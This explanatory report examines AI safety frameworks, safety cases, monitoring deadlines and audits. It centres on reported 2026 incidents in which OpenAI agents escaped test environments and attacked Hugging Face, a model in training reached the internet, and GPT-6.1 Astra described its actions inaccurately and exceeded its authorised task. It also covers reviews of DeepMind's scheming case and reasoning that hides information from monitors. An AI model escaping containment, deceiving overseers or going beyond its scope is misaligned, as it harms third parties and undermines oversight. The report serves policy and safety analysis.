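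California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court could count differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could far exceed the penalties.

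Private groups can't sue under SB 53. The charity Public Citizen and three other organisations have instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### A minimum level of detail

Regulators could weaken the incentive for vagueness by requiring each developer's framework to state a measure, a limit of the developer's own choosing, the number of trials, and the result that would stop a release. The company that promised "appropriate testing" would then have to specify how much testing it would do. If it chose 10 jailbreak attempts, customers and journalists could see that its competitor had promised 500.

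A regulator can also set the limits. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from a panel of four experts. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that these would cover safety, security and transparency and refer to national and international standards. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December.

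Developers can reasonably object that limits fixed by law would be slow to correct. Anthropic had to drop the fixed buffer in its early policy, and a legislature would take longer to correct such a mistake. The objection is weaker against a rule requiring developers to set and state their own limits, because they could still change the numbers.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, places this choice among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Singer and colleagues say that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but leave society exposed to serious dangers if they wait. They support having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. They present SB 53 as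 a first step that should produce evidence for later laws.

That approach also needs a minimum level of detail, even if it lets the developer set every limit. An official can't verify that safeguards are "sufficient" unless the company has said what result would make them insufficient. If each framework used its own measures, a legislature would have little evidence it could compare across companies.

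Any such rule would have to cover changes to the promises. In its framework, OpenAI says it will publish material updates, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. A developer on that schedule could relax a limit on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that fails the old limit, and disclose the change on 31 March. Requiring publication before a weaker limit takes effect would prevent this, while still letting the developer change a limit that had turned out to be wrong.

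## Safety cases and response-time goals after the 2026 agent incidents

A law can require a developer to state limits for its system, but someone still has to show that the system stays within them. Engineers in older industries do this with a safety case. OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for its own training runs in September 2026, two months after agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also set time limits for noticing and stopping such behaviour.

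### Claim, argument and evidence

According to Feakins and colleagues, the first formal safety cases date from 1965, in the UK's nuclear industry. Many engineers now divide a safety case into three parts, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines for AI. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system. *Evidence* is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The writer also states the conditions under which the claim holds. The table shows an invented safety case for the coding agent.

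| Part | Entry | How a critic could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Release 4.3 damages records outside its task in at most 1 task in 10,000, with 90 per cent confidence | Show that the limit is too loose for a database with 40,000 customers |
| Conditions | The agent works unsupervised at night on the order database | Find a team that also uses it on the payroll database |
| Evidence about the agent | It attempted no forbidden deletion in 300 test tasks, which supports a limit of 1 in 100 | Show that the test left out the most dangerous tasks |
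| Evidence about the approval gate | It stopped all 300 forbidden deletions in a test, which supports a limit of 1 in 100 | Show that engineers invented all 300 and the agent's own mistakes look different |
| Argument | Damage requires both failures, and they are independent, so the combined limit is 1 in 10,000 | Show that people tend to approve a deletion when the agent is confidently wrong |

A critic could accept both test reports and still reject the claim, because neither report shows that the two failures are independent. If a safety case contains only a claim and test reports, nobody has to defend the assumption of independence. Feakins and colleagues found that an argument was also missing from a published template for AI safety cases, which links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". That claim would be hard to defend even with an argument,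 because no finite number of tests can show that the risk is zero.

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and its researchers have since written several sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. DeepMind has also published an example, an argument about scheming that outside reviewers examined.

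These researchers also added a kind of argument suited to AI, the *inability argument*, in which a developer claims that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. The developer can then release a weak model without first proving that its safeguards work, but the argument fails as soon as the model gains the ability.

### Claims that a system is "no worse than" another

*A Structured Approach* reviews earlier work on AI safety cases and sorts their parts into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. One type of argument is comparative, meaning that the system is acceptable because it is no worse than some baseline. Developers often rely on comparisons because there is no list of correct answers to test against. The paper's case study, for example, is a government system that evaluates companies' bids for public contracts. Experts may disagree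 about which bid should win, so a tester can't simply count the wrong decisions.

The paper points out that nobody ever formally certified many of the human or automated systems used as baselines. A new system could therefore be no worse than its predecessor and still be unacceptable.

"No worse than human evaluators" also can't be measured until someone specifies which evaluators, which errors and how large a difference counts as worse. Suppose people wrongly reject 5 per cent of qualified bids and the new system 10 per cent. A test with 100 qualified bids on each side would find no statistically significant difference about three times in four, and the supplier could then report that the system had performed no worse. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is at most 1 percentage point worse, a tester needs about 5,900 qualified bids on each side, and even then a system exactly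 as good as the people would have only an 80 per cent chance of passing.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If each release may be 1 point worse than the one before, ten releases can lose 10 points without breaking the rule. The system may also change between releases, because many companies build on a language model that another company maintains and can update without notice. After such an update, the safety case no longer describes the deployed system.

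### Safety engineers' objections

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers write safety cases too late. Most of the AI work they surveyed argues that a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, such decisions could include changing the training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or rejecting a design that would make its reasoning harder to read.

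They also object to dividing the argument by stage, for example with a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. This objection is fair, but a developer that waited until it could cover every stage would have no argument for the training run already under way.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases help. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who argues that the format has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers who prepare a safety case properly gather evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to bad safety cases. But the Nimrod's safety case was bad even though it came from an industry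 with decades of practice.

AI developers also lack agreed rules for deriving a safety requirement from a hazard. A car engineer can look up a steering fault's integrity level in a table, and that level determines how strict the work must be. A developer who lists the hazard "an agent leaves its test environment" has no such table and has to decide how often this may happen, how quickly someone must notice, and how much evidence is enough.

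### What OpenAI's documents covered before July 2026

In mid-July 2026, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published less than two months before the attack, covers part of this hazard. Its section on loss of control describes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". The section also covers autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, but names only murder, assault, extortion and theft. It doesn't list breaking into another company's computers, although a lawyer might argue that taking data counts as theft.

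The stated operating conditions did not cover most of the danger, because the agents were being tested inside OpenAI and the framework covers internal use only in "some cases". The older Preparedness Framework did apply to models in development, but at that stage it required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risks only once a model reached a Critical threshold.

Neither framework set a limit on how often an agent could leave its test environment or how long it could stay out. The Frontier Governance Framework's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion describe a catastrophe, and an agent can break into several companies without causing one. Its loss-of-control tiers rank what a model can do but don't specify a failure rate for unauthorized actions. OpenAI called most of these tiers exploratory.

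Two OpenAI employees had described the hazard more precisely months before the attack, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. They emailed top executives with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

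The emails described what NASA would call a condition, a present fact that someone could have checked. In a hazard log, the concern would have had an owner, a status and a record of who decided to carry on. The executives might still have made the same decision, but they would have had to sign it, and reviewers would have found the entry still open at the next safety review.

### Targets and timings from August to November

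Over the next few months, OpenAI published time limits and timings for several parts of its response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported the August targets. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* covered a replay of the July attack and a September incident in which a model in training reached the live internet. The November figure is for Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs, described in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. All the figures come from OpenAI.

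| Month | Figure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 30 minutes | A concern surfaces | The system issues an alert | Target |
| August | 30 minutes | Staff have an alert about a likely serious breach | They show that it is false or pause the activity | Target |
| September | Up to 15 minutes | The model in training reaches the internet | The system issues an alert | Measurement of one incident |
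| September | 3 minutes | The system issues that alert | A person starts to review it | Measurement of the same incident |
| September | About 2.5 hours | A person has acknowledged that alert | Staff stop the run by hand | Measurement of the same incident |
| October | About 30 minutes | The July agents escape, in the replay | The security team gets an alert | Measurement of one replay |
| November | 35 seconds | Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job | The job can get no more output from the model | Stated maximum |

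The August targets apply to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier model Sol. From 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, they also applied to all other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

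Reports differ on when the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for sending an alert begin. Help Net Security reported that they begin when a concern surfaces, while ARY News reported that they begin with the suspicious behaviour itself. Only the second version limits how long an agent can act before anyone knows. If an agent misbehaves at midnight, the monitor detects it at 6 a.m. and the alert goes out at 6.20, OpenAI has met the first version of the target but missed the second by almost six hours.

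Neither version specifies what share of incidents the monitor must catch. An incident the monitor doesn't detect has no alert time, so OpenAI could meet the target on every recorded alert even if the monitor missed half of the incidents.

The second August target is better because it covers cases where staff are unsure whether an alert is real. Staff who can't show within half an hour that an alert is false are expected to pause the work. Without such a rule, a team with a deadline could keep a run going for as long as the evidence stayed ambiguous. The rule applies only to alerts about a "likely" violation of a "critical" security boundary, and OpenAI still has to decide which alerts those are.

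The September incident tested these targets about a month after OpenAI announced them. The alert came in time and a person looked at it almost at once, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. According to NDTV, OpenAI said that an automatic stop had failed and that staff were then unsure whether to end the run. If the August rule covered this run, as seems likely, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The incident also shows why a numerical deadline is useful, because OpenAI could have argued that two and a half hours met a promise of a "prompt" response.

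### What one replay can prove

In October, OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from July. The monitoring raised an alert at a point in the recording more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them, even with a delay as long as September's.

The replay is good evidence that the new system would catch the July attack, but weak evidence that it would catch a different one, because OpenAI's engineers improved the monitoring after studying that incident and knew what it had to find. One success in one trial is also weak evidence of a high detection rate, since a monitor that catches only 1 incident in 20 would still pass such a test 5 per cent of the time. To support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, OpenAI would have to detect all of about 59 independent staged incidents.

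It would also need to report false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alert every half hour, whatever the agents were doing, would have caught the July agents too. If a monitor checks 100,000 harmless tasks a day and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, staff receive 100 false alerts a day. If each takes half an hour to rule out, that is 50 hours of work, a full day for six or seven people. Staff may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, or pause so much research that managers relax the rule.

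### What the 35-second limit covers

Control Room's 35-second limit applies only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop a job. In September, 35 seconds would have been less than 0.5 per cent of the delay. Control Room fixes part of what went wrong by giving staff and monitors one dependable way to stop a run, but it doesn't specify when they should use it.

OpenAI attributes the 35 seconds to a design choice that lets the service handle a large volume of requests, and it wants to reduce the delay to zero. The figure is therefore a maximum set by the design, whereas the September timings came from an event. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed independent test results under different conditions, how often it had used Control Room to end jobs, or how many of those cases were false alarms.

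"Stop" also means only that the model can produce no more output for the job. CIOL points out that the underlying research process may keep running, so a command the agent has already sent might still take effect. The limit covers only research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the need greatest there and already has other ways to take down models that serve customers.

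If Control Room itself fails, the system refuses all requests. This is a safe state in the car engineers' sense, because work stops when the safeguard breaks rather than continuing without it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that the rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and would extend to other research within days.

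Together, the two August targets and the November limit allow slightly over an hour between the first concern and the stop. The July agents took more than a day to reach Hugging Face, so an hour would have been ample, but it would be far too long for an agent with write access to a live database. Because a single 30-minute limit is too slow for some hazards and perhaps stricter than necessary for others, an AI developer could set a separate limit for each kind of access it gives an agent, as car engineers do for each safety goal.

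### Safety cases for training

OpenAI paused training and other tool use for its most capable models after the September incident, and The Insider reported that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new abilities emerge as models improve.

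The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, along with the way staff approve a run. The fullest account of the approval process is 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- A colleague outside the case's authorship writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
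- Senior leaders then review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
- The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

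Most of these rules are easy to check. An auditor can find out whether a dissent report exists, who wrote it and how the team replied. Requiring the report also gives one person the job of arguing that the run is unsafe, which partly answers Greenblatt's worry. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a related idea, reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, because the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A dissent report is less demanding, since its author only has to criticise a case that someone else has written. Its value will depend on whether its author can annoy the training team without repercussions.

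The vetoes are a stronger safeguard than a majority vote, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model. The employees who wrote to executives before July could also raise their concerns, but the company went ahead despite them.

The technical guidelines are less definite. They call for monitoring with high *recall*, meaning that it catches a large share of real incidents, but the published accounts don't give a percentage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with "specific blocking thresholds". A measurable goal needs such thresholds, but the article doesn't give their values.

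Under another guideline, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This is a sensible precaution in case an engineer is asleep, but it would not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged that alert within minutes and the confusion came afterwards. The August rule fits that case better because it requires a pause unless staff can show that the alert is false.

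The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by employees or customers. They therefore divide the safety argument by stage, which Feakins and colleagues dislike, but they also require it earlier than most AI safety cases do. Because developers have to defend a run before continuing it, they can still change the training.

Raj reported that by November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI had called safety cases aspirational only six weeks earlier. Its staff may have worked fast, or the approved documents may be simpler than the safety cases OpenAI described as its ideal, since approval shows only that someone signed them off.

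OpenAI also wrote in November that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Of the safety requirements OpenAI has adopted, this may be the easiest to check, because it has no threshold to dispute. Any training job that reaches the internet violates it, as the September run would have. OpenAI says it keeps testing this barrier by having teams of its strongest models try to get through it.

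### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

On the same day as the guidelines, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

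Jain described a trade-off behind the result, in which a more persistent agent is more useful but may also keep going when it should ask for permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. If the coding agent is similarly persistent and the database refuses a deletion, it could look for another way to delete the records instead of reporting the failure.

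Both behaviours that OpenAI cited can be measured. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) already listed tests of whether that earlier model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users. But neither Rai, Mint nor Jain's quoted remarks give a pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders therefore know which standards the model missed, but not by how much, or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the scores, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

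OpenAI's decision to give up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is still better evidence of a working standard than most of what developers publish. A company is unlikely to give up the launch of a flagship product for a standard it doesn't take seriously. A secret pass mark can stop a release just as well as a public one, but at the next release the company has a commercial reason to lower it, and nobody outside can see whether it did. Customers can compare the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, with those of earlier models, but they would need the September pass mark to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.

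## Who audits these documents for completeness, and what they find

Outsiders can check what a company has published, but not a pass mark it keeps private. Since 2025, researchers have looked for gaps in model cards, safety frameworks, company filings and a safety case. Some counted the fields that developers had filled in (form). Others looked for hazards that the documents left out (coverage) or for proof behind the claims (evidence). A document can do well on one test and badly on another, so readers need to know what the researchers counted to interpret a score.

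### Fields in model documentation

A program can't compare what developers write about a topic if each developer gives the section a different name. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) collected 947 different section names from the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and from 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence terms appeared under eight.

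More than 90 per cent of the 100 cards described the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. About 65 per cent mentioned safety tests and about 60 per cent mentioned bias, often superficially. These figures are probably too high for Hugging Face as a whole. Rao and colleagues examined every card on the site and found that only 14 per cent had a section on risks. Mamirov and colleagues cite a 2024 study of about 32,000 cards as evidence that the site represents AI documentation in general, but their own 100 cards may not represent the site.

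Mamirov and colleagues then scored the documentation of 50 models against a weighted list of items. Software searched the web for each item, and three language models labelled what it found as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic received about 80 per cent of the available points, while most developers received less than 60 per cent.

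The largest gaps were in safety. Tests for deceptive behaviour are worth 4 points per model, and the developers lost 148 of the 200 points available across the 50 models. They also lost 124 of 200 points for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety.

The totals depend heavily on the weights. A detailed description of a model's architecture earns 4 points, but the results of red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, earn only 1. If the search misses a document, the language models may mark its contents as absent. The paper describes its list as having 23 items, but the published table has 36.

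The 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the search problem by using information that developers supplied directly. Mamirov and colleagues point out that this makes the index depend on companies' cooperation and self-reporting. It may also give a company credit for information that a hospital choosing a model would never find.

### Instruction files for coding agents

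Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to work there and what they may do. More than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted the format by December 2025. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, tested 34 of these files for five elements:

- a definition of finished work
- criteria for judging its quality
- limits on what the agent may do
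- different handling for different kinds of data
- a check before anyone accepts the result

Three language models scored each file, giving each of five elements 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 102 scores, 38 (37 per cent) fell below 2.5, Zietsman's threshold for an incomplete file. He reports this as 37 per cent of files, but it is a share of scores, and each file received three. Claude put half of the files below the threshold and Gemini only 15 per cent, so the choice of model could more than triple the failure rate.

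There are other reasons to treat the 37 per cent figure with caution. Zietsman's scoring rules set the threshold at 3.0, but his results use 2.5. He discloses that the file with the highest average was his own, and he says the models had no information about its author. In his later paper on aviation, Zietsman writes that 37 per cent of "AI governance documents" fall below the threshold, which is a far broader category than instruction files from 34 public projects.

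The pattern of gaps is more reliable than the percentage, because all three models identified different handling for different kinds of data as the weakest element. Most files included instructions for how to work, such as which tests to run, but not for how to judge whether the work was correct. Many also described the task, such as "Review the changed files", without limits such as "Do not suggest rewrites of unchanged code". A file for the overnight coding agent could list every test command but omit the instruction to stay out of the live order database.

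One file in the sample referred agents to a second document that didn't exist, so an agent that followed the reference would have found no rules. A program could catch this fault in seconds.

### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

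The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding and modelling risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

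The gap is largest for governance, probably because companies can copy good practice from other industries. Any company can appoint an executive responsible for risk, but the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. Companies can achieve less on risk analysis, and they have a better excuse for falling short, because some of the methods don't exist yet.

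All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified before. A framework may therefore cover biological weapons and cyberattacks in detail but have no process for finding other dangers.

These scores measure whether a commitment is written down, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. A company would score zero for a strong internal audit team that its framework doesn't mention, and could score well for promising an audit it never carries out. SaferAI's researchers state both limits. They also applied a standard from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a developer could reasonably dispute the criteria as well as the scores. To make that easier, they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

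The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34 per cent is for a version no longer in force.

### Hazards missing from DeepMind's safety case

Someone other than the developer has to analyse the system, because counting fields can't reveal a hazard that the developer never wrote down. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument each spent about one day a week on this for three months, about four person-months in total. Each first read the argument alone to avoid adopting the others' opinions. They then tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the author's natural tendency to look for signs that it was safe.

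DeepMind described three ways a scheming model could cause harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, this was a useful start, but DeepMind did not put the dangers into a structured hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings. DeepMind gave no argument that these three were the only ones that mattered. It also set no numerical target for reducing the risk, so nobody could say how good the evidence had to be.

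DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but it gave no measurable condition that would end this period early. If a successor released after six weeks were far better at evading oversight, readers could not tell from the text whether the argument still applied. A better limit could be a test score, such as a success rate on the stealth tasks, above which DeepMind would have to redo the analysis.

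The reviewers also challenged a central assumption, that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and were as stealthy as the most skilled humans. They looked for disasters that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

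In both the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases, one change reached a critical system and ordinary checks failed to stop it, though nobody had hidden anything. CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample because a model with permission to release software updates could do similar damage without being especially stealthy. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the $1 billion minimum the reviewers had set for severe harm.

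The reviewers judged DeepMind's test results somewhat more favorably. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in real use.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company, so it may have a hazard log they didn't see. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it as support for a release decision, which is a stricter standard than a research paper normally faces.

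The review took four person-months, which is a long time for a company that wants to release a model next week. But the reviewers noticed many of the main problems on first reading, and they spent much of the remaining time building the hazard analysis and system description that DeepMind had not supplied. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the argument back early and asked for the missing documents.

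### Incidents that company filings didn't mention

Coverage is easier to test after harm has happened, because a researcher can check whether the company had mentioned that kind of harm beforehand. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using the reports that US-listed companies must file. These reports must describe any risk a reasonable investor would consider important.

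One audit sorted 1,901 AI incidents into 24 types of risk and checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk before and after each incident. The filings mentioned it both before and after in 845 cases, and only after in 99. In 950 cases, half of the total, they didn't mention it at all.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk in the first incident but not the second.

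| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents never covered | Recent incidents never covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discriminatory or toxic output that harms groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

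Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the last row. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, the filings covered an average of 29 per cent of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1 per cent in the real data. The likely reason is financial, since individuals rarely sue a company for damaging public debate in general.

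The improvement in the other rows may come more from broader wording than from better analysis. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general. A company that mentioned all 24 types in one vague paragraph would have perfect coverage by this measure. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that named the product, technology or harm involved.

Investor filings serve a different purpose from system cards, and a company may lawfully leave out a harm that costs it nothing. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any publicly traded company except Alphabet. But researchers could apply the same method to system cards by checking, for each incident involving a model, whether the card published beforehand had listed the hazard. Developers have less excuse for omitting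 a hazard from a system card, since its readers include the people who may get hurt.

### Results that nobody can repeat or compare

A document may list the right hazard and cite a test result, yet give too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. In 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model used to choose words.

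Developers left out more than outsiders did. When both reported on the same test, outsiders filled in 16.6 per cent of these settings and developers filled in none.

Few results have been independently checked. Only one party had published a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases.

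Differences of that size matter when a safety promise depends on a score. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 on a hacking test, and reports that its new model scored 58. An outside tester using different settings gets 62. If the framework doesn't specify the settings, both can claim to be right about whether the model needs the stronger safeguards.

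Many of the benchmarks behind these figures measure general skills such as mathematics and programming rather than safety. The study also counts what is in the collected records, so it may count a setting as missing if the developer described it only in a long PDF.

Developers can also use one word for different measurements. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) looked for this problem in what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about *chain of thought*, a model's written-out reasoning. A safety case that relies on monitoring this reasoning needs evidence that the text is readable and honest. Davies and Bearman chose five indicators and marked each company's disclosures as full, partial or absent.

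| Indicator | What it shows | Result for all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant parts of the model's design | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model really reached its answer | Partial |
| Detection | What share of harmful actions the monitoring system misses | Partial |
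| Uplift | How much better monitoring works with the reasoning than with the actions alone | Full |

Google DeepMind reports naturalness in line with the 0-to-4 scale that Davies and Bearman recommend, while Anthropic and OpenAI define readability in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish faithfulness results but test for it differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports.

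The choice of test matters because reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. A model may settle on an answer before writing a plausible justification. To catch this, a tester can add a hint to the question and see whether the reasoning mentions using it. A model may also hide information in its exact choice of words, which a tester can check for by rewording the reasoning and seeing whether the model's performance drops. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so if one company reports 90 per cent on the first and another reports 90 per cent on the second, the two figures measure different properties.

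Davies and Bearman argue that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each. Their table supports a weaker conclusion. On four of the five, no company earned a full mark. All three companies earned one on uplift, but they used different tasks and metrics.

Disclosure has still been useful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, which gave critics the information they needed to respond. But OpenAI still released the model, and a disclosure rule without a limit would not have required it to act differently.

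### Who has to be audited

Most of these researchers chose their own targets and worked from public documents. The law requires outside checks in only a few cases. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system for a purpose such as hiring generally checks its own technical file against the Act and signs a declaration that the system complies. An outside body must assess certain biometric systems if the company hasn't fully applied the European standards. AI in a medical device generally goes through the outside assessment that the device already needs.

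The company that writes the hazard analysis for a hiring program usually also decides whether the analysis is complete. If the system causes a serious incident, the company must report it to the authorities, but Allmendinger and colleagues note that it does not have to tell the public.

Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. A rule like this creates demand for auditors, and a registry such as California's can help companies find them, but neither ensures that an audit is thorough.

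Other checks are voluntary. According to the Associated Press, the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, although it would be breaking its commitment.

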